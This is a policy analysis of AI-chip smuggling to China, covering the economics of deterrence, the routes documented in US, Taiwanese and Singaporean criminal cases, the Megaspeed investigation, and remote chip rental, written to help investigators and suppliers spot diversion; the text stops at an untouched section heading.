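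Late detection can still expose a repeat offender's earlier shipments, as Epoch AI points out. If each monthly shipment has a 5% chance of exposure, a smuggler who makes 20 has a 64% chance of getting caught at some point, and prosecutors can then charge him for the whole series.

### Why arrests can raise the reward

Removing some sellers makes the trade more profitable for the rest if the price rises and their risk stays the same. With F equal to P, a 5% chance of seizure was enough to eliminate the expected profit at late 2025 prices. By April prices had risen, partly because of enforcement, and a smuggler facing the same 5% chance could expect to make about $320,000 a server.

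The same mechanism works in reverse when supply grows. *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* reports that B200 servers cost more than 4 million yuan in mid-May 2025, when they first reached China in large quantities, and 3 to 3.5 million two months later. With a lawful price of $326,000 and the same k as before, the fall from 4 to 3.5 million yuan lowered the break-even rate without a penalty from 36% to 27%, so competition among smugglers made their trade easier to deter.

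Enforcement can still leave the remaining smugglers worse off. In the previous section's supply-and-demand model, it raises the cost of smuggling a server by $400,000 but the price by only $200,000. The reward grows only for sellers whose costs and risks rise by less than the price. An arrest therefore deters other smugglers to the extent that they think they could be arrested too.

The Super Micro indictment suggests that this effect can be weak. According to Fortune (2026), an executive sent Liaw a news article about accused chip smugglers and wrote that he was very concerned. Liaw allegedly reassured him and kept asking about orders. In August 2025 a broker sent Liaw a Justice Department press release about further arrests. Liaw allegedly replied with sobbing-face emojis and kept working with the other two defendants.

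### Deterrence and the price of risk

The break-even formula is a simple case of the theory that the economist Gary Becker set out in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Becker treated an offender as someone who weighs the gain from a crime against the probability and size of the punishment. If p is the probability of conviction, Y the gain, f the punishment in money terms and U the value he puts on money, then his expected utility is

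p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

and he offends if this exceeds what he could get lawfully. The formula above assumes that he does not mind risk and has no better use for his time, with Y equal to P − C − k and f equal to P + F.

A low probability of a large punishment can deter such an offender as much as a high probability of a small one. Becker's analysis favours large fines because catching people costs a government much more than fining them. In the April example, tripling the penalty from $1 million to $3 million a server halves the break-even rate, from 21% to 10.5%.

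This works only if the offender can pay, which server builders and large distributors can do but a shell company with a rented office cannot. The builders and distributors also have a lawful business to lose. A broker who stays in China may never face a US court. Gerut counts nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures in 12 months over illegal transfers of semiconductor technology to China. More than 80% of that seems to come from two cases that didn't involve smuggled AI chips, one against Applied Materials and the other against the chip-design software company Cadence, which agreed to pay $95 million.

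Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimate that several smuggling cases from 2024 could each have led to penalties of more than $200 million, but they note that smuggling American technology into China has rarely led to any penalty. The likely profits from three reported cases were more than double BIS's annual enforcement budget.

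Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman's *Risks and Prices* (1986) applies similar reasoning to the market for illegal drugs. Dealers charge more to make up for the risk of arrest, seizure and violence, so enforcement raises prices like a tax. Competition keeps their profits down, because new dealers enter whenever the price more than covers the risk. The small markups on chips in 2024 fit this account well, since few smugglers had much reason to expect punishment.

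Seizures should hurt chip smugglers much more than drug traffickers, who can replace a lost shipment at little expense because drugs are cheap to produce compared with their street price. If the authorities seize 20% of shipments, a chip smuggler has to send five servers for every four that arrive. At April prices, this raises his cost per delivered server by $145,000, or 14.5% of the selling price. For a drug that costs a tenth of its street price to buy and ship, the same seizure rate adds only 2.5% of the street price. But the difference shrinks as the premium on chips grows, because at $3 million a server the $145,000 is only 5% of the price.

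Chip shipments are also fewer and larger. A drug trafficker with hundreds of couriers can treat seizures as a predictable expense, while a chip broker with one $50 million order can lose everything in one seizure. The broker will probably want much more than the break-even price, or insist that the customer pay first. Splitting the order spreads the risk but creates more invoices and shipments for investigators to find. Each chip also has a serial number, which can link a server found in China to its first buyer.

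The comparison also assumes free entry, which is doubtful. Many people smuggle opportunistically, some through trading companies that also do lawful business, the researcher Erich Grunewald told The Wire China. But all of them need someone who can get servers from a few manufacturers and distributors. When servers are scarce, part of the premium goes to whoever has that access, even if they take little risk. Dealers inside China also take little risk, because resale is legal there, so their share of the markup reflects scarcity, financing and speculation more than fear of arrest.

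### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats everyone in a scheme as one smuggler, but each participant has a different amount at stake. If the Chinese customer has paid in advance, he loses the money when agents seize the server, while the front buyer loses mainly his commission. A front buyer who makes $20,000 on a server and faces a $1 million penalty breaks even at a detection rate of 2%. He may be the easiest person in the chain to deter, if he lives where the authorities can arrest him.

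Prison is the main punishment for people who cannot pay large fines. Hsu faced up to 10 years, and another defendant in the same investigation faces up to 20 years if convicted. The maximum sentence does not grow with the number of servers, so prison is a weaker deterrent per server in a large scheme than in a small one. A broker who would need $5 million to accept the risk of prison adds $50,000 to the cost of each server in a scheme of 100, but only $5,000 in a scheme of 1,000.

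A smuggler who gets caught may also lose his future supply. For someone who only smuggles, this does not change the break-even detection rate, because at that rate his future shipments would also earn nothing on average. An established reseller would lose his lawful sales too if Nvidia or a server builder stopped supplying him, and these may be worth far more than one smuggled order. A supplier can also cut him off on suspicion, long before prosecutors could prove a crime.

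Some buyers do not need to earn back what they spend on chips. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026) quotes an FBI official's allegation that Greg Lui, the owner of a California technology company, sold the Chinese government hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of American AI technology. A state-backed buyer can raise the price, P, until someone accepts the risk, or cover the loss when a shipment fails. With no penalty, a high enough price makes smuggling worthwhile at any detection rate below 100%. If the penalty equals the black-market price, the break-even detection rate cannot exceed 50%, however much the buyer offers.

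## Routes documented in criminal cases

Since early 2025, prosecutors in the United States, Taiwan and Singapore have brought at least eight cases over the suspected diversion of AI chips. Most involve a similar route. A company orders chips or servers in its own name and declares a destination that needed no licence at the time. Someone then changes the packaging or the paperwork, and the goods go on to China. The cases differ mainly in where the goods left the declared route, which determines who could have noticed the diversion.

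| Case | Goods | Value | Period | Alleged route | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro, New York | Servers with H100, H200 and B200 chips | $2.5 billion bought, at least $510 million of it diverted in a few weeks | October 2023 to 2025 | US, Taiwan, elsewhere in Southeast Asia, China | Sun pleaded guilty, Liaw pleaded not guilty, Chang is at large |
| Hao Global, Houston | H100 and H200 chips | At least $160 million | October 2024 to May 2025 | US, Hong Kong, China and other places | Hsu and his company pleaded guilty, two other men face charges |
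| Janford Realtor, Tampa | 400 A100s exported, 50 H200s stopped | $3.89 million in payments from China | Up to November 2025 | US, Malaysia and Thailand, China | Four men charged in November 2025 |
| ALX Solutions, Los Angeles | Nvidia chips | Tens of millions of dollars | October 2022 to July 2025 | US, Singapore and Malaysia, China | Two men charged in August 2025 |
| EarthMade, Los Angeles | Servers with restricted chips | Over $300 million | 2023 to 2024 | US, Malaysia and Singapore, China | Lui arrested on 1 October 2026 |
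| Zheng, Kelly and English | Servers with Nvidia chips | Millions of dollars sought | Not stated | US, Thailand, China (planned) | Three people charged in March 2026 |
| Keelung, Taiwan | 130 B300 servers, 74 of which allegedly reached China | About $72 million at the lawful price | Not stated | Taiwan, China | Nine people charged on 24 August 2026 |
| Singapore | Dell and Super Micro servers | $390 million | 2023 to 2024 | Singapore, Malaysia | Three men charged in February 2025 |

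Much of what follows is alleged in indictments and still unproven. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* covers five American cases with 14 defendants. The cases have produced some guilty pleas and judgments, and one ruling that excluded key evidence.

The dollar values in these cases measure different things, so adding them up is misleading. In *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, Dennis (2026) gives a total of roughly $974 million for four of the cases. That total combines the servers one group diverted over a few weeks, another group's exports and attempted exports, and the money a third group received.

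### Super Micro

The largest case involves people inside the company that built the servers. Wally Liaw, the co-founder, was in charge of business development and sat on the board. Steven Chang was general manager of the Taiwan office, and Willy Sun was an outside broker. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the alleged route:

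1. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They told executives at a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls "Company-1", to order servers as if for its own use.
2. The defendants and the executives prepared false records that named Company-1 as the end user, so that Super Micro would approve the sales.
3. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in Southeast Asia.
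4. Company-1 had a logistics firm repack the servers in unmarked boxes, which then went to China.

The goods left the declared route only at the fourth step. A customs officer who opened a crate between California and Taiwan would have found that its contents and destination matched the papers. The false information was about who would use the servers, and Super Micro's compliance staff were best placed to check that at that stage. When they, and later the US government, went to inspect the servers, the defendants allegedly showed them dummies.

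Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, but they give no figure for other periods and do not allege that every server went there. At around $300,000 a server, $510 million is about 1,700 servers with 13,600 chips, weighing more than 200 tonnes before packaging. Dennis treats the $510 million as the total Company-1 forwarded, but it is a minimum for about three weeks.

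The group may have hurried to move servers during that burst because Southeast Asian sales were expected to need a licence soon. Companies were due to start complying with the Biden-era plan for worldwide licensing on 15 May 2025, and it became clear only a few days earlier that the government would drop it. The dates also match the arrival of large quantities of B200 servers on the Chinese black market in mid-May, after which their price fell.

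Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The March indictment had charged each man with three counts. EconoTimes dates his plea agreement to 12 November, a month after AsiaOne reported the plea. Under the agreement, he must provide information and testify if prosecutors ask. He is under home detention in New York until his sentencing on 8 September 2027.

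His plea is much better evidence of the scheme than the indictment alone, but it does not establish what Liaw knew. Liaw is due in court on 3 May 2027. Chang lives in Taiwan, and US authorities have not arrested him. Super Micro is not a defendant. According to Constantin, the company said in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme.

### Houston

The chips in the Houston case were allegedly relabelled before they left the United States. In the first of the case's two branches, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Their shipping papers misdescribed the goods and named false recipients. According to Dennis, the labels included "adapter modules" and "computer servers". "Computer servers" was vague enough to be partly true, which makes it harder to challenge than "adapter modules".

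Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney in Houston, described Hao Global as a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources", yet it had placed a $55.6 million order with Lenovo. Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025, and Ganjei called Hsu's conviction the first in an AI diversion case, according to KEDT (2025). The court set Hsu's sentencing for 18 February 2026. His company could be fined up to twice the gross gain from the offence.

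The second branch concerns Tom Gong, who owned a technology company in New York, and Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a large Beijing IT company. The US Department of Justice alleges that both conspired with employees of a Hong Kong logistics company and a Chinese AI company. Front buyers told sellers that the chips were for American customers or for countries where no licence was needed. The chips went to several American warehouses, where Gong's workers allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels with labels for "SANDKYAN", a company that does not exist. The export papers then described the chips as generic computer parts.

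Yuan allegedly recruited people to inspect the relabelled chips for the logistics company and agreed to tell them not to mention China. After federal authorities detained some of the goods, he allegedly discussed what story might get them released. Investigators seized more than $50 million worth of chips in the whole operation.

A front buyer's first purchase leaves no export record, because the seller believes the customer is American. The first export document appears only after the chips are relabelled, and it names the wrong product. Customs inspectors could catch this at the port by examining the chips, because relabelling an H200 does not change the hardware. The same inspection would have found nothing wrong in the Super Micro case.

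### Small companies in Florida and California

Janford Realtor, in Tampa, had a real-estate name but had never completed a property deal, according to prosecutors. Fox Business' *2 Americans, 2 Chinese nationals accused of illegally exporting Nvidia GPUs* names the four defendants as Hon Ning Ho, Brian Raymond, Cham Li and Jing Chen. They face charges that include smuggling and money laundering. Fortune (2025) traces the alleged route from Alabama, where Raymond lived, through Malaysia and Thailand to China. A senior Justice Department official accused the group of "creating fake contracts", as quoted in MCAC's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). (MCAC is Maryland's centre for sharing intelligence between police agencies.)

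The group allegedly exported 400 A100s before agents stopped a shipment of 50 H200s. If the $3.89 million from China was only for the A100s, the buyers paid about $9,700 a chip, close to the lawful price. That would leave the smugglers almost no profit, so investigators may have found only part of the money. Fortune also reports an allegation that China's military wanted the chips for weapons design and testing, but the route through Malaysia and Thailand does not show who finally received them.

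Prosecutors in Los Angeles charged Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, who ran ALX Solutions. They allegedly shipped tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips between October 2022 and July 2025, according to Al Jazeera's *US charges Chinese nationals with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China*. The controls began in October 2022, and according to the prosecutors' affidavit, the company was founded shortly afterwards.

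According to the affidavit, ALX made more than 20 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. These companies did not appear to pay for the goods. The money came from businesses in Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from a Chinese company in January 2024. A freight company can lawfully receive a server for a customer, but it does not run a data centre, so the papers should have named another company as the final user. That company would normally have paid.

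Greg Lui, owner of EarthMade Computer, allegedly ran a larger scheme through the same two countries, Malaysia and Singapore. Kovar reports that EarthMade bought restricted servers in 2023 and 2024 and sent them through these countries with documents that named permissible users. Two Malaysian shipping companies paid EarthMade more than $176 million between January and October 2024. These payments need an explanation because exporters usually pay shipping companies.

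In one transaction Lui ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each. This was an ordinary price, so it would not have given a supplier reason to suspect him. At that price, the $300 million would correspond to more than 1,000 servers. EconoTimes describes a Los Angeles case in which the papers for shipments to Malaysia or Singapore appeared valid when the goods left. Neither destination required a licence then. But an exporter who knows that the goods will continue to China needs a licence from the start, so the offence can begin in Los Angeles even if the goods do not leave the declared route until Kuala Lumpur.

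In the remaining American case, Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English allegedly tried to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a Californian hardware company and send them to China through Thailand, according to MCAC's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* (2026). In CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, Nvidia says that the buyers tried several times but failed its checks and received no chips from it. This is some evidence that checks before a sale can work, although it does not show whether the same people could have bought chips from a less careful reseller.

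### Taiwan and Singapore

The nine people indicted in the Taiwanese port city of Keelung include some who worked for Nvidia and Super Micro, according to PBS's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China*. Super Micro described two of those arrested as former employees, and Nvidia said it would work with the Taiwanese authorities.

The case involves 130 B300 servers, of which 74 allegedly entered China. At the April 2026 prices from the earlier sections, those 74 would have cost about $41 million to buy lawfully and sold for $74 million. According to a document from the prosecutors, company staff must visit any customer who orders more than eight high-end servers. The group handled 16 times that number, so whether anyone made the visits, and what they recorded, should be important evidence. A stricter rule about when to make a check will not help much if the staff responsible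 for it are part of the scheme.

In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to suppliers about who would use their servers. Two of the men are accused of deceiving Dell and Super Micro in 2024, and the third of making a false claim about the end user in 2023. The servers were worth about $390 million, and the government said they had gone from Singapore to Malaysia.

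Singapore does not consider itself legally bound to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but a false statement to a supplier can be a crime under Singaporean law, punishable by up to 20 years in prison. American prosecutors usually try to show that the servers reached China, but prosecutors in Singapore can make their case without doing so. Suppliers therefore have a reason to ask every buyer for a written statement of the end user, even when they doubt it will stop a dishonest buyer, because the statement can later support a prosecution in the buyer's country.

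### What the routes have in common

The front buyer concealed the Chinese customer, and declaring a destination such as Malaysia meant that no official had to approve the sale before the chips shipped. That left the supplier as the only party with both a reason to ask about the end user and the power to stop the order, but stopping it would mean losing the sale.

The November 2026 rule removes part of this protection because BIS would now see the name of a buyer like Company-1 in advance, though it would still have to find out that the buyer was lying. The rule does not add Taiwan to the list, but a server shipped through Taiwan to one of the five countries now needs a licence for the second leg.

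The exemption for buyers with American headquarters deserves attention because Hao Global, Janford, ALX and EarthMade were all American companies. An address in Texas or California is weak evidence that a buyer is genuine. When BIS reads the suppliers' monthly reports, it will need to ask who owns the American buyers and what they do, much as it would for a licence application.

Repacking is less common than the other elements. Prosecutors describe it in the Super Micro and Houston cases, while the published allegations in the EarthMade and ALX cases concern documents, recipients and payments. An inspector who looks mainly for altered labels will miss a server that travels through Kuala Lumpur to China in its original box, with its own serial number.

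These cases probably overrepresent routes that pass through the United States, because American prosecutors can most easily reach people, bank accounts and warehouses at home. A company in Singapore that buys servers built in Taiwan and sends them to China may break American law without leaving any documents in an American office. The Keelung and Singapore cases suggest that such routes exist, but two cases are too few to tell how common they are.

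### Insiders and small resellers

Schemes that involve insiders need different checks from those that use small resellers. Hao Global and Janford were weak fronts, because anyone who looked up their previous business could have asked why a shell company or a real-estate agency needed data-centre chips. Company-1 was presumably more convincing, since it bought $2.5 billion worth of servers over two years and had allies among the supplier's senior staff, who could help it prepare records that the compliance staff would accept.

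This helps explain why Company-1's purchases were worth about 16 times the Houston exports and eight times Lui's. An insider can also obtain servers when they are scarce, which a new reseller usually cannot do. But an insider leaves traces inside the supplier, such as emails, sales records and approvals, and has a career and property to lose if prosecuted. The supplier can look for these traces if its compliance staff do not report to the people who make the sales.

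Payments are more revealing for small resellers. Hsu paid Lenovo his $1.5 million deposit two days after receiving the same sum from Hong Kong. Lenovo could not see where the money came from, and Hsu's bank, which could see both transfers, may not have known what he was buying. An investigator would need both sets of records to connect the Hong Kong money to the purchase. A large buyer like Company-1 may pay from its own accounts and collect from its Chinese customers later, in which case the supplier's bank records would look normal.

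### Traces at each step

None of the traces below proves diversion. A new cloud company may order far more hardware than its past revenue would suggest, and many lawful importers have goods delivered to a freight company. The traces are more informative in combination. For example, a freight company that receives and pays for the servers is much harder to explain than one that only receives them.

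| Step | Trace | Cases | Who is best placed to see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | The purchase is far too large for the buyer's business or has nothing to do with it | Hao Global, Janford | Server builder or distributor |
| Approval | Sales staff help the customer prepare its end-user records | Super Micro | The supplier's compliance staff |
| Payment | The money comes from China, Hong Kong or a shipping company instead of the named user | Hao Global, ALX, EarthMade | The front buyer's bank |
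| Delivery address | The goods go to a warehouse or freight company with no data centre | Gong's warehouses, ALX | Supplier, carrier or customs |
| Export papers | The description is vague, or does not fit the value and weight of the goods | Hao Global, Gong | Customs or carrier |
| Packaging | The maker's labels are missing, or the brand does not exist | Super Micro, Gong | Warehouse workers or customs inspectors |
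| Onward shipment | Heavy electronics leave for China or Hong Kong soon after a server delivery | Super Micro | Customs in the transit country |
| Storage | Serial numbers do not match the machines, or someone has moved the stickers | Super Micro | Inspectors with the server builder's records |
| Coordination | Messages discuss quantities and delivery addresses in China | Super Micro | Investigators who have obtained the phones |

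## Data-centre operators as buyers, and remote use from China

An order for data-centre chips would look suspicious from a real-estate agency but not from a data-centre company, which rents out computing power and may need thousands of chips. A genuine neocloud (a company that specialises in renting out AI chips) can be a year old, with a dozen staff and a lot of borrowed money.

Once the chips arrive, the operator may install them, store them until a building is ready, rent them to a Chinese company or send them on to China. The purchase order looks the same in each case, and one operator can do all four with different deliveries. Many operators also lease space in other companies' buildings, so an unfamiliar delivery address is normal. All this makes the uses hard to tell apart. For example, after more than two years of investigation into the Singapore company Megaspeed, nobody has publicly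 established where all its chips are.

### Who owned and ran Megaspeed

Megaspeed used to be 7Road International, a Chinese gaming company with ties to state-backed investors, according to *Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance* (Cheong, 2026). It changed its name around March 2023, when Huang Le, known as Alice Huang, became a director and managing director. She left the board that November, and James Tan, a Singaporean, joined it the same day.

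Yet a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) describes her as chief executive in June 2025. Megaspeed says she left on 30 August 2025, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Singapore's police warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role. A supplier who checked the list of directors in 2024 would have missed one of the people who controlled the company.

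Who controls Megaspeed matters because, since October 2023, a company with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China has needed a licence for these chips wherever it installs them. Megaspeed could therefore have broken American law even if every chip stayed in Malaysia. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found a web of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. According to a letter that Senator Cotton's office published in October 2025, based on press reporting, the company had near-empty offices in Malaysia and Singapore, and Tan lived in Shanghai.

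Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, adds that the Chinese technology company Alibaba, a Megaspeed customer, reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. The loan alone doesn't make Alibaba Megaspeed's parent company. The location of Megaspeed's headquarters is less certain, because staff in Singapore told New York Times reporters that most of the directors were based in China.

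### The 50,000 missing chips

Between 2023 and November 2025, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $4.6 billion, or about $34,000 each. Thairath Online, a Thai news site relaying Bloomberg's reporting, attributes the figures to Malaysian and Indonesian customs data and says more than half the chips were Blackwells. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 of the chips, according to Grunewald.

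Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, describes the gap differently. In this account, the count Nvidia gave US officials of the chips its hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed was 50,000 too low. If so, Nvidia may not have known the missing chips existed and may never have looked for them, whereas in Grunewald's account it looked and could not find them.

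Late arrivals could account for part of the gap. Malaysian trade records list 17,544 of Megaspeed's GB300 chips, a Blackwell model, as arriving in November 2025, equal to about a third of the missing number. Nvidia told Bloomberg in mid-November that its inventory checks had found everything in place, so any chips that arrived after the checks would appear in the trade records but not in the inspectors' count.

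The total may also count some servers twice. It combines two countries' records, so a server that entered Malaysia and later moved to Indonesia would appear in both unless the analysts removed duplicates. A list of serial numbers would show whether this happened.

In December 2025 Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there. It later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Nvidia had "counted every one". But Nvidia has not published the number it found in the warehouses.

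The other explanation is that Megaspeed sent the chips to China. Nvidia told Washington it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they held no Megaspeed hardware. Their statements cast some doubt on the 86,000 as well as on the remainder.

In early 2026 Indonesian police searched the premises of Megaspeed's local subsidiary at the FBI's request. An unnamed official quoted in *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (Soeriaatmadja, 2026) said they found server racks, apparently still packed, and no AI chips. The subsidiary uses another company's office in Jakarta and also rents data-centre space 45 kilometres away, so empty racks at one address would not show what was at the other.

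The same official alleged that most of Megaspeed's hardware had probably gone to Indonesia, and that investigators believed much of it then went to China, "possibly by private jet". Private jets could plausibly have carried only a small part of it. At 130 kilograms for every eight chips, 50,000 chips weigh about 810 tonnes. Moving them would take some 400 flights by a business jet carrying two tonnes at a time, or about eight flights by large cargo aircraft.

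Either explanation leaves it unclear how the GB300s arrived in November 2025, five months after Nvidia says it banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed. Megaspeed may have ordered them before the ban, or bought them from a company that already had them. If so, a supplier's ban can take months to stop deliveries, or can fail to stop resales of chips the supplier no longer owns.

Megaspeed denies smuggling. On 12 November 2026 Tan announced that a US law firm would inventory all the company's chips and review its compliance with export controls. He also said that Megaspeed had cooperated with BIS inspections. The inventory could clear the company if it lists the serial number and location of every chip and BIS can check them against the sales records. A total without those details would add little to Nvidia's earlier assurances.

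### Jensen Huang's testimony

Nvidia was an awkward choice of auditor because it had sold the chips.

On 3 December, Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia had investigated its shipments to Megaspeed, and that Megaspeed had blocked part of the investigation. He said data centres often keep servers in boxes for weeks or months before setting them up, but Nvidia eventually came to think that Megaspeed "didn't want us to look at all the boxes", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China, but was still investigating.

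An auditor who could not open every box could have missed proof, so the lack of it is weak evidence about what the boxes contained. His testimony is also hard to reconcile with his earlier claim that Nvidia had counted every chip, unless Megaspeed later gave the inspectors full access.

The order of events is unclear too. The US government dates Nvidia's "no sell" decision to June 2025, but the best-known audit took place late that year, so Huang may have been describing earlier inspections. Stanciuc also reports that Nvidia told Bloomberg in November 2025 that it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off, and had been told no. This is an odd question to ask if Nvidia had already cut Megaspeed off in June.

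Huang's written statements became more cautious within two days. On 1 December he told two House committees that Megaspeed had not diverted chips "to the best of my knowledge". Hanson (2026), in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony*, points out that his Senate statement said only that he "did not believe" it was doing so. The second wording would remain true even if investigators proved diversion. Teter testified separately between the two statements, and the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee said his account did not match Huang's.

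Jensen Huang was clearer about smuggling in general, telling the Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). A week earlier, Bloomberg had reported that restricted Nvidia chips were in a Chinese data centre linked to Alice Huang, and had traced one GB300 rack there to the server builder Gigabyte (Bonifacic, 2026, *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center*). Megaspeed imported the same model, but that does not link the company to this rack.

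### What investigators have done so far

The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 after its own monitoring detected suspicious activity. In May 2025, it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean officers carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, which was still open in early December 2026.

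On 25 November BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List, its blacklist of foreign buyers. Exporters now need a licence to send them any item covered by US export rules, and can expect a refusal. According to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), BIS based the listing on a "significant risk" of involvement in diversion and did not state in the rule that any diversion occurred. BIS can therefore cut off a suspicious operator long before prosecutors have a case, but Megaspeed already had its chips when it was listed.

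Singapore police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed offences related to suspected false declarations about server purchases. They barred her from re-entering the country and are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

Bain Capital's data-centre unit removed Megaspeed as a tenant, Tom's Hardware reports. An eviction gives investigators an opportunity, because someone has to arrange transport for the servers, but the servers may also end up somewhere unknown.

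### Renting as a substitute for smuggling

A Chinese developer can rent chips abroad, send its data and programs over a network, train a model remotely and download it. The finished model is a set of files, so it works as well in China as one trained there. Distance matters little in a training run that lasts for weeks, but more when a company runs a model for the public, because each user waits for an answer.

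Megaspeed's business with Alibaba is the best-documented example. Megaspeed bought Nvidia servers, installed them in data centres in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia and Indonesia, and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Under BIS's old position on remote access, such rentals were generally lawful if neither the owner of the chips nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China. The doubts about Megaspeed's ownership therefore also cast doubt on whether its rentals were lawful.

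Nvidia has treated such rentals as part of a strategy to keep the world's AI running on American technology, while critics in Washington call them a loophole. Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, cited reports of Chinese developers using chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand and said this "cannot be tolerated" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A rented chip gives a Chinese developer much the same computing power as a smuggled one, but the United States can still press the operator to end the rental, which it cannot do once a smuggled server is in China.

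For most customers, renting is also far cheaper. At Liquid Compute's late November rate of $7.19 per chip-hour, an eight-chip B300 server costs about $42,000 a month. Shenzhen dealers were asking $3 million for one in early December, enough to rent it for nearly six years, and the rent includes electricity and maintenance. A buyer willing to pay the black-market price probably has a reason to keep the work in China, such as confidential data or a fear that a foreign operator will cut off access.

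AI developers can also rent smuggled chips. According to Chinese financing filings that Grunewald cites, the developer Moonshot AI rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. The servers belong to a drone distributor, which got them from an arm of an internet alcohol retailer. Moonshot disputes the filings.

### How the November rule changes the choice

A Chinese customer that loses its rented chips under the rule of November 2026 can rent in China, use less computing power or look for smuggled chips. Suppose Megaspeed had rented to Chinese companies all 86,000 of the chips that Nvidia found, and these companies replaced a tenth of them on the black market. That would take 8,600 chips, about two thirds of what the Super Micro defendants allegedly diverted during their busiest three weeks. Even a small shift from renting to the black market could therefore be large compared with the smugglers'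 supply.

Operators also now have a strong financial reason to divert servers, where a year ago they had little. In late 2025 a B300 server sold in China for about $85,000 more than its lawful price. An operator could earn that much in a little over three months by renting the server out at $4.55 per chip-hour. At December 2026 asking prices the gap is $2.45 million, or nearly five years' rent at the higher November rate. These are gross figures, and the asking prices may be inflated.

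An operator that loses Chinese customers does not have to sell to smugglers. Rents worldwide in late November were still more than 50% higher than a year earlier, so most operators can probably find other tenants. Operators must also account to BIS for more of their activities. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computing power they provide to Chinese customers from the rest, which would also make their records easier to check.

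The new licence requirement for five countries probably makes smuggling harder for operators there that still need to buy chips. It does less to prevent the smuggling of chips that have already arrived. If smuggling rises after the February 2027 deadline for existing rentals, operators that lost their Chinese tenants and did not replace them would be the first to check.

### Telling an operator from a conduit

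*Power capacity* limits how many chips an operator can run. Nvidia's H100 server draws at most 1.25 kilowatts per chip, so 136,000 chips would need up to 170 megawatts before cooling, and the 50,000 missing ones up to about 63. Grunewald applies the same test to OBON, a Bangkok company that reportedly received at least $2.5 billion worth of servers in the Super Micro case. Those servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts, while all of Thailand's data centres together have only a few hundred.

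A lack of power is the most plausible innocent explanation for servers still in their boxes, so it does not prove diversion. A genuine operator should be able to show a contract that states when power will be supplied. After that date, meter readings are better evidence than the contract, because an operator can reserve capacity it never uses.

Installed racks are better evidence than a delivery receipt, but they can be empty or hold dummy servers. The Super Micro defendants allegedly filled a site with dummies. An inspector can check whether servers are working by looking at the site's electricity use and network traffic.

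*Customer records* should show large payments, since an operator that rents out 50,000 chips at an assumed $2 an hour receives about $73 million a month. Contracts, invoices and usage logs should agree with each other and with the bank statements. They also identify the users, which helps BIS apply the new rule. But a customer that finances the operator, as Alibaba reportedly did with Megaspeed, could pay for chips it doesn't use, so investigators should give more weight to usage logs than to payments.

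*Time spent in boxes* is expensive for a genuine operator. An operator that leaves a B300 server unused for three months loses about $126,000 in rent at November's rate, almost a quarter of the server's lawful price. It might accept that loss while it waits for a building or a power connection, but this explanation becomes less plausible as the months pass. Megaspeed's 17,544 GB300s cost $787 million. If it had rented them out from the month they arrived, they would have brought in about $700 million within a year, even at the $4.55 an hour that a B300 earned then.

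## How many chips get through, and how known cases came to light

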